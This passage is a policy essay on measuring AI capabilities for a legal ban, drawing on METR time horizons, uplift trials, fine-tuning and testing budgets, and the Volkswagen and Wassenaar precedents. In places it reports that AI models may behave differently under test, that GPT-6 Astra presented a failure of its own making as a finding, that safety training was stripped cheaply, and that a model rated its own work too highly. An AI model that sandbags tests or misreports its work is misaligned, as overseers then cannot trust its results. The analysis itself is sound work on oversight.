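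Yet Epoch's tasks are only one sample of real work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and they think choosing fields by share of the economy is a mistake. If a legislature wrote only "a broad range of tasks", the regulator would have to choose between these samples.

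Research groups also change their task samples for reasons that make no sense in a legal test. In an earlier round of the same project, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do. But if a regulator removed every task that models had mastered, no model would ever match people on the remaining tasks.

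The sample also has to include work that a computer can't mark. METR, the evaluation group that analysed OpenAI's training record, added open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A test of only programming and mathematics would have missed both weaknesses.

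### Which humans, and with what

METR also runs the best-known comparison of models with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can.
2. METR averages the times of those who succeeded, and this average is the task's length.
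3. The model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts an even chance of success. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

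METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a freelancer or new employee would. Somebody who already knew the project would need less time, so a model that keeps up with these professionals may still be well behind the people who normally do such work. In Epoch's study, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. Whether AI matched human performance on the data centre analysis therefore depends on whether it is compared with a contractor or an employee.

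METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, counting those failures raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50 percent success threshold with people's success rates, which suggests that models reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives these rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. That seems right for a legal test too, because a law shouldn't treat a model as superhuman for finishing tasks that people abandoned because the pay wasn't worth the effort.

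A test that compares an AI system with people also has to define a fair comparison. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts players in unfamiliar interactive environments. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and calls this effectively human parity on the benchmark. Counting actions reasonably measures how quickly a player learns, but it leaves out the computing the model does between actions. A regulator who gave the model and the human players the same budget in dollars might get a different result.

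The regulator must also decide which tools the people in the comparison may use. By 2026 many professionals use AI all day, so testing them without it gives an artificially low human score. But if they may use the model being tested, that model will rarely outperform them.

### Part marks and pass marks

Epoch's 65 percent is the share of items on the checklist for human employees that a model's work met, not the share of jobs it finished. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that every one of the October tasks would have been returned for revision or rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a text budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A regulator would score such a model at about two-thirds of human performance by counting checklist items,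 but at zero by counting acceptable jobs.

Automatic marking tends to overstate AI performance. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own research work. At 80 percent success, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from Epoch's index, but even a tenth of that gap would matter in court. Using AI models as judges would not solve the problem, since the models in Epoch's study rated their own output above better human work.

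The pass mark can matter more than anything else. METR's basic curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. At 50 percent, the left side is zero. At 80 percent it is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β. Take β = 0.6 as an illustration. The factor is then about 5, and a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 2.4 hours. At 99 percent the factor is about 200, and the horizon is under four minutes. If the law banned models that can do eight hours' work, this one would be illegal at the first pass mark and legal at the other two.

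The right pass mark depends on the ban. An AI system that can attack a network again and again at little cost is useful to an attacker even if only one attempt in ten succeeds. Someone who wants to replace an accountant needs a system that succeeds much more than 80 percent of the time. METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99 percent reliability because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

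Equal steps on these scales don't represent equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legal limit at ten minutes would have separated models that hardly differed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. If that is right, a law that bans models "10 percent better than people" has no settled meaning.

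### A model near an eight-hour limit

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a law banning models with a horizon above eight hours, Opus 4.6 could have been ruled either legal or illegal. The adjustments in the table come from analyses of METR's data in general, so applying them to one model is only an illustration.

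| Choice or source of error | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Over eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own estimate | 12 hours | Yes |
| A different, equally reasonable curve (largest reduction) | 7.8 hours | No |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 15 to 18 hours | Yes |
| Human times too high or too low by the typical difference between people | 5.2 to 28 hours | Unclear |
| METR's 95 percent interval | 5.3 to 66 hours | Unclear |

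The reduction for a different curve comes from a METR research note (2026), which found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are already about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and ignore how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. In a prosecution, qualified statisticians could therefore disagree about a model's horizon and testify for opposite sides.

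Much of the trouble comes from a shortage of long tasks. The set METR used then had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR 2026). Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measured time for 29 percent of all the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

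This speed makes the errors look smaller in one respect. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3, like the one in the table's fourth row, amounts to about four months of progress. A legislature that wants to halt development at roughly the right stage could accept that. ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis, so a regulator can trust the trend more than any single figure. But a court has to decide about one model on one date, and the measurements are least reliable for that purpose.

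### Measuring the help itself

Some of the precursor abilities in the bills concern what AI enables a person to do, such as "uplift" in making a biological weapon. A regulator can test for these by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, rather than comparing the model with a human.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless.

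The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be completion of the three central tasks, but they reported others as well.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Narrowly not |
| Cell culture, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | Yes |

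The best argument for making the regulator name the measure before the test begins is that a prosecutor would otherwise choose the third row and a defence lawyer the first. The main result is also weak evidence of safety, because only nine people in the two groups completed all three tasks. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

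The researchers later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. That would meet the civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not, but not the criminal standard, which requires a court to be sure. If a law banned models that double a novice's chance of success, these results would neither establish a breach nor rule one out, because 2 lies inside the range.

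The AI group did have higher completion at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Whether that counts as uplift depends on whether the legal definition covers progress towards a virus or only a finished one. The comparison with the internet also matters, because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

The trial's main lesson for a legal threshold is that a benchmark score can't substitute for measuring how much a model helps a person. Leading models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they gave these novices at most a modest advantage. However, the method is slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Waiting for such a trial before every release would delay products by half a year, but without waiting, a regulator would be judging new models on evidence about old ones.

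### No success in 300 attempts

If a model fails all 300 times that testers ask it to break into a copy of a company's network, they still haven't shown that it can't. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

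A success rate of 1 percent would allow 10,000 successes in a million attempts. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real users would try. A model may do better for someone who prompts or modifies it more skilfully than the testers did. A ban on systems "capable of" breaking into networks should therefore state a success rate and the conditions that apply.

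Errors also add up when a regulator tests many models. Imagine 40 models, of which 2 really do meet the definition of a banned system. The test has 90 percent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 percent of the banned models, and 95 percent specificity, meaning that it clears 95 percent of the lawful ones. On average it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 banned models | 1.8 | 0.2 |
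| 38 lawful models | 1.9 | 36.1 |

Slightly more than half of the flagged models are lawful, although the test sounds accurate. It has an 86 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one lawful model. Wrong flags outnumber correct ones because there are so many more lawful models than banned ones. If 20 of the 40 models were banned, the same test would flag 18 correctly and only 1 wrongly.

Testing the flagged models a second time helps a great deal if the second test's errors are independent of the first test's. On average, 1.6 banned models and 0.1 lawful ones would remain flagged. But the regulator would then miss about a fifth of the banned models instead of a tenth. And if the first test went wrong because its tasks were badly chosen, repeating it with the same tasks would mostly repeat the mistake.

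### What a court would need

The regulator has to publish a fixed protocol before anyone tests the model. The protocol should specify the abilities to be tested, the people in the comparison, the budgets, the marking and the pass mark. The regulator should keep the questions secret, because developers sometimes train models to do well on known tests. The protocol must also set the statistical method and a procedure for handling any errors found in it. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. If the old figures had put a company's model over a legal limit, the company would want the prohibition lifted, and perhaps compensation.

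*Independent testers with access* are harder to arrange. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on an unusual amount of inside information. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, and supporters of a ban might well share it, but a court couldn't base a judgment on evidence that one side had blacked out. It would need closed hearings in which the judge and both sides' experts could see everything, especially because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

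The testers' findings must also be *repeatable*. Another team, using new tasks from the same specification, should be able to reach the same verdict, which requires access to the model in the form the first team tested. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A ban would have to require developers to preserve an exact copy of every model under investigation, along with the software that connected it to its tools. If the model may be dangerous, the copy would also need to be kept secure.

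Finally, legislators have to decide who has the *burden of proof* when a measurement is uncertain. They can't leave this to the testers, because it isn't a scientific choice. With an eight-hour limit and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, Opus 4.6 would be illegal if the law used the best estimate. It would be legal if the state had to show that the whole interval was above the limit, and illegal if the developer had to show that the whole interval was below it. The state should have the burden when the penalty is prison. When a developer wants permission to release a new model, there is a good case for giving the developer the burden, since it has the model and can pay for more tests to narrow the interval. The same measurement could then be enough to delay a model's release for a few months but far from enough to convict the people who built it.

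## Capabilities that a test does not show

A test records what one version of a system did on certain days with a certain budget, while a ban applies to whatever the system can do. Premise 4 of the case for output definitions is that a developer can escape such a definition only by giving up the banned function. Suppose a law bans AI systems that can break into a company's network unaided, and a model fails every attempt in a fair test. A customer may still get it to succeed by training it a little further or by running a thousand copies together. The model may also perform worse in the laboratory than in use. And if the law bans building such a model as well as selling it, testing the finished model comes too late to prevent the offence.

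### What "easily modified" requires of a tester

Some legal definitions cover what a model could do after a customer trains it further. Executive Order 14110 applied to a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order applied even if the developer had added safeguards. The text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill published by the U.S. Congress uses almost the same phrase for superintelligence, as does the first summary from Sanders and Casar. Neither the order nor the summary defines "easily".

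To apply the phrase, testers have to change the model themselves. They would remove its safeguards, train it further on the banned task, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and let it run for longer. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have improved the models of the time as much as such changes did. Most of the techniques they surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Other researchers that year removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200.

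A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on that material, over ten times more than earlier defences had. But they could still use the missing information if they received it while running, for example through a search tool.

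A test can also underestimate a model's capabilities by stopping too early. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which models attacked a mock company network, a task with 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, and the person running the attack needed no extra skill. With the smaller budget, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. The best single run by any model completed 22. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what an attacker could do with more, and stopping at 100 million could have the same effect, because results showed no sign of levelling off.

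Giving a model more time or a browser leaves its weights unchanged, so it may not count as "modifying" the model. The answer depends on whether the law refers to a model or a system, and Sun and colleagues note that it can be unclear which of the two a given modification changes. A drafter can avoid the question by writing "modified, equipped or operated so as to exhibit".

### A budget for "easily"

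The phrase also leaves open who would do the modifying. If the resources of a company with a huge cluster counted, nearly every frontier model could "easily" become a more powerful one, because the company could simply continue training it. The clause makes more sense if it refers to a customer, or to a thief with a copy of the weights, and gives that person a fixed budget.

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a similar budget for another purpose. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For a ban, $10 million would be far too high a limit on what counts as an easy modification. Magic trained a leading base model from scratch for about $4 million, so a tester with $10 million could build a new model and attach it to the old one. The budget has to be well below the cost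 of creating the ability without the tested model, or the result shows nothing about that model.

However, money alone is a poor measure of difficulty. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training on the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's models withstood takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed could do that in under nine hours, for about $25 in rent. The harder part for an attacker is finding suitable training text and knowing how to use it. A law would therefore need to limit skill and time as well, for instance by giving two engineers with published methods a month and $20,000. Even the skill limit becomes less useful once somebody posts an altered copy of the model online, because the next person only has to download it.

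A regulator can get more useful evidence by exceeding the budget. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained them further to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both subjects. If a skilled team with ample computing power can't produce an ability, an ordinary customer probably can't produce it easily. But a team's success doesn't show that an ordinary customer could do the same, because it may have depended on the team's unusual skill. And even if a team fails in 2025, someone with a better method might succeed in 2027, when copies of the weights will still be in circulation.

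### Before there is a model to test

Sobel's bill and the Sanders–Casar summary both cover development, and the summary calls for a new agency to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". But before training, there is no model to modify or test. *Legal Considerations* also warns that people may not know all of a frontier model's abilities even after building it.

One answer is to forecast a model's capabilities from smaller models. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company predicted the model's final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a programming test. But OpenAI reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth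 taking, after being told how the bet turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 did far better.

A ban on AI systems that can hack or design weapons would require forecasting those particular abilities, and such forecasts are less dependable than forecasts of loss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its analysis. Forecasts of loss can also be wrong. Anyone who extended OpenAI's earlier trend into 2026 would have missed the sevenfold acceleration.

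A law can still use a forecast if it requires only that the forecast be reasonable, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did. A company whose reasonable forecast turned out wrong would not have broken such a ban, which is fair to the company, but the dangerous model would still exist.

Regulators could instead require tests during training. Developers save copies of a model along the way, called checkpoints, and testers can examine each one. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It also set a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, so that a warning test would detect a model well before it became dangerous.

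Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, which puts the warning level at 10. Testers examine a checkpoint at 9.9 units and find no warning signs. The next test comes at 39.6 units, and the developer stops in time, but the model is now within a factor of about 1.5 of the dangerous level. A new way of prompting it that is worth a fivefold increase in compute, like many of those in the 2023 estimates, would take it past that level.

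Checkpoints from early training are also awkward to test. They have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions or use tools, so testers have to train each one a little further first, and the test result depends partly on how well they do this. If the developer keeps training during the test, the result applies to an outdated version of the model. A ban enforced this way would also need to protect a company that finds a prohibited ability at a checkpoint, stops training and reports it, because otherwise the company would have a reason not to test for one.

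Tests at release come later still, since a company's own staff may use a model for months beforehand. For risks from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

### Presuming the purpose

MIRI's draft agreement presumes that unauthorised large-scale development is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors don't need to measure a system's abilities at this stage. They only need to establish how large the project is and whether it has permission, and they can do both before training ends.

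The agreement bans the largest training runs even without the presumption, but the presumption also affects how other states may respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of superintelligence projects. A state that trained an unauthorised model for a harmless purpose could therefore face a response meant for an attempt to build something that might destroy humanity.

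The presumption would often be factually wrong. A firm that secretly trained a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the limit for a ban while using about half as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which is far from superintelligent. The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who has to explain what a hidden cluster is for. Its operators know and could have asked for permission, while outsiders can see little beyond chips and electricity use. This argument is much stronger if a state can rebut the presumption by opening the site to inspectors.

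If a country copied the presumption into its criminal law, its courts might reject it. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court struck down a presumption that a person who possessed marijuana knew it was illegally imported. The Court required substantial assurance that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proven one. A secret run at 10²⁴ FLOP almost certainly wouldn't meet that standard as proof of an intention to build superintelligence. A legislature can avoid this problem by making the unauthorised run itself the offence, but that defines the ban by an input.

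### One model or ten thousand agents

Testers also have to know which configuration of a system to test. In September 2026 Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One agent would have to run continuously for about a century to do that many hours of work. If a law banned systems that outdo the best mathematicians, it would matter whether "the system" meant one copy of the model, the whole group, or the group together with its software tools.

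The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". A company's lawyer could argue that "a particular model" means a single copy, which might never have found the proof alone. A prosecutor could reply that the software coordinating the agents is also a "program". The definition that Sun and colleagues propose would probably include the group of agents, since a system can contain several models.

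| What counts as the system | Does it include the Navier–Stokes result? | Main difficulty for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model | Only if one copy could have done it | A developer can keep each copy below the limit and sell thousands |
| The group of agents | Yes, if the agents could have done it without their tools | A customer can create a banned system by buying more copies |
| The group and its tools | Yes | Ordinary software becomes part of a banned system |

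A low success rate for one copy doesn't show that a large group would fail. If each of 10,000 copies had one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, and their attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be above 99.99 percent. OpenAI's agents didn't have to work independently, and a group that shares partial results could do better.

But someone has to find the one right answer among thousands of wrong ones. In mathematics, a proof checker can do that automatically, so much of the group's power comes from the checker. Breaking into a network doesn't require a checker, because the attacker can tell whether it got in. For a business plan or a military strategy, there is no quick way to tell which of 10,000 proposals is best, so extra copies probably add less. The case for counting the whole group is therefore stronger for a ban on hacking than for a ban based on general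 office work.

The most practical rule may be to test the largest group of copies that the developer uses itself or sells to one customer, with the tools it normally supplies. The developer knows how large that group is, and a company that sells access can limit how many copies each customer runs. A developer that publishes the weights cannot enforce such a limit. In that case, testers could measure groups of 1, 10 and 100 copies and estimate what a larger group would do, but this is another forecast, with the same risk of missing an ability that appears only at a size nobody tried.

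### A car that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that met a performance standard only during tests. American rules were similar to an output definition because they limited the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust without prescribing the engine's design. Regulators measured the exhaust while a car ran through a set pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

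Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. The software was in about 482,000 cars with 2-litre engines in the United States and about 11 million worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

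Premise 4 would have failed in the Volkswagen case. The company's cars passed the regulators' tests, but it kept the cheaper, dirtier way of running the engine. The government could still prosecute because American law separately prohibited "defeat devices", which make pollution controls less effective in normal driving. A capability ban would need a similar rule against building a system to do worse in tests. The EU responded to the scandal partly by adding road tests in 2017. It first let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in these tests, because road conditions vary and portable instruments are less accurate.

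Road tests of car emissions work because a car produces exhaust on every trip. But an AI model that can break into a network may go months without anyone asking it to, so monitoring ordinary use could miss the ability entirely. AI models may also behave differently when tested, even if nobody designed them to.

### How far outside reviewers trust the tests

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's claim, in its August 2026 risk report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and training meant to make the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"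 and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version that were missing from the public one led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

If the main reason for thinking a model safe is that its abilities are limited, the case for its safety depends on measuring those abilities well. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting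 several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Anthropic had run into the same shortage of hard tests earlier in the year. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, found that models had nearly reached the top score on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic's conclusion about what its models could do therefore depended mostly on a survey of 16 employees. METR didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

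METR had far more information by November, when it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had supplied a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but still couldn't say whether they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It thought it plausible that they had. A regulator enforcing a ban at that threshold would have had to decide whether the models had crossed it.

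Better access can't solve the whole problem, because there is no settled method for assessing the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests, and hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. Under a ban, a model's official clearance should therefore expire after a few months, or sooner if someone finds a way to make the model more capable with few resources.

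## Lawful uses caught by mistake, and fair notice

Testing a model after modification, or in large groups of copies, makes a capability ban harder to evade, but it also brings more lawful products under the ban. An AI system that can break into a company's network can also help the company find its weak points. Governments have already defined hacking tools and drugs by what they do, and their experience suggests how much lawful activity such definitions cover and what happens when officials try to exempt it.

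### Hacking tools and the people who repair networks

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states that coordinated their export controls, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". The drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, spyware that its maker marketed to secret police agencies, according to Just Security. Under their definition, intrusion software is "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do at least one of two things:

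- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

The states controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

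Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that the definition of intrusion software covered ordinary defensive work. Microsoft's Detours library changes the path of running programs to patch, monitor and debug them. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in a similar way. The definition exempted debuggers and a few other kinds of tool by name, but security products combine many techniques, and no short list could cover them all. Leaving samples of intrusion software uncontrolled didn't help much, because researchers now mostly need to exchange automated tools that find flaws and generate attacks, and those tools were controlled.

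The requirement about avoiding detection or defeating protections seems to exclude some of these examples, since a firewall doesn't normally hide from antivirus software. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, answered that the requirement excludes little of value, because defenders gain little from studying attacks that existing protections already stop. Bratus's deeper objection was that officials wanted to describe a capability without asking about anyone's intentions, but a program's code doesn't show which execution path is "standard", because that depends on what the programmers meant the program to do. An attack makes a program do something they didn't intend, and so do many security patches.

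The US Commerce Department nevertheless proposed a strict version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. The proposal expressly covered products for penetration testing, in which a company has its own network attacked to find weaknesses. Applicants would have had to provide source code on request. The department would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

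Commenters warned that the victim of an attack might need a licence before sharing an infected device with a foreign forensic specialist, according to the law firm Covington (2018). The department published 32 answers to frequently asked questions, but they didn't end the opposition. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) recounts that the department received almost 300 comments, went back to Wassenaar and obtained three changes in December 2017:

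1. The phrase "command and control" replaced the broader words "operation" and "communication".
2. The control on technology no longer applied to information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
3. The control on software no longer covered products that only deliver basic updates.

The US rule of October 2021 keeps a formal licence requirement, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exempts exports to most destinations. The exception excludes embargoed countries, many foreign governments, and most private buyers in countries such as China and Russia, although banks, insurers and hospitals there can still buy most of the tools. Exporters also can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021)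 expected about 170 extra licence applications a year, a small number for a control that had caused so much alarm, though it extrapolated part of that estimate from general technology exports.

The exemptions also gave exporters new ways to avoid the control. Tools with certain encryption functions stayed in an older category that had its own exception, so an exporter could have avoided the new limits by adding encryption to a hacking tool. In 2022 the department applied the limit on unauthorised use to that exception too, a change that the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) described as closing a loophole. Publishing a tool for anyone to download still takes it outside the export rules.

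These fixes would work poorly for a ban on building AI systems that can hack. An exporter can check who the buyer is, but a developer training a model may have no buyer yet, and one who publishes the weights never finds out who uses them.

Functional definitions don't have to be this broad. The same 2015 proposal included a control on equipment for monitoring internet traffic that covered only products performing every function on a list. That control drew far fewer comments. A seller might avoid such a definition by leaving out one function. The export rules partly prevented this by also prohibiting the export of equipment that the exporter intended to be combined into a complete system.

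### A ban on whatever affects the mind

British drug law used to rely on a list of substances and chemical families under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. When the government listed a drug, chemists altered the molecule and shops sold the result as a "legal high". The list has grown to include more than 500 new psychoactive substances, according to the Home Office (2018). In 2015 the policing minister, Mike Penning, promised to end this "game of cat and mouse" (Left Foot Forward, 2018).

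The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 added a ban based on a substance's effect, whatever its chemical structure. It covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", meaning one that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Making or supplying such a substance for people to consume carries up to seven years in prison. Possession for personal use is legal outside prisons.

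Coffee and beer meet this definition, so the Act exempts caffeine and alcohol, along with tobacco, food, medicines and the drugs on the older list. People also get high by inhaling glue and petrol, so a supplier is guilty only if they know that somebody is likely to consume the substance for its effects, or are reckless about it. This protects hardware shops but gives little help to a dealer who prints "not for human consumption" on the packet.

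Some prosecutions collapsed in 2017 over the exemption for medicines, after sellers of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, pointed out that hospitals use it as an anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal then ruled in *R v Chapman* that canisters sold for recreational use were not medicines. In 2023 the government put nitrous oxide on the older list anyway, which also made possession a crime.

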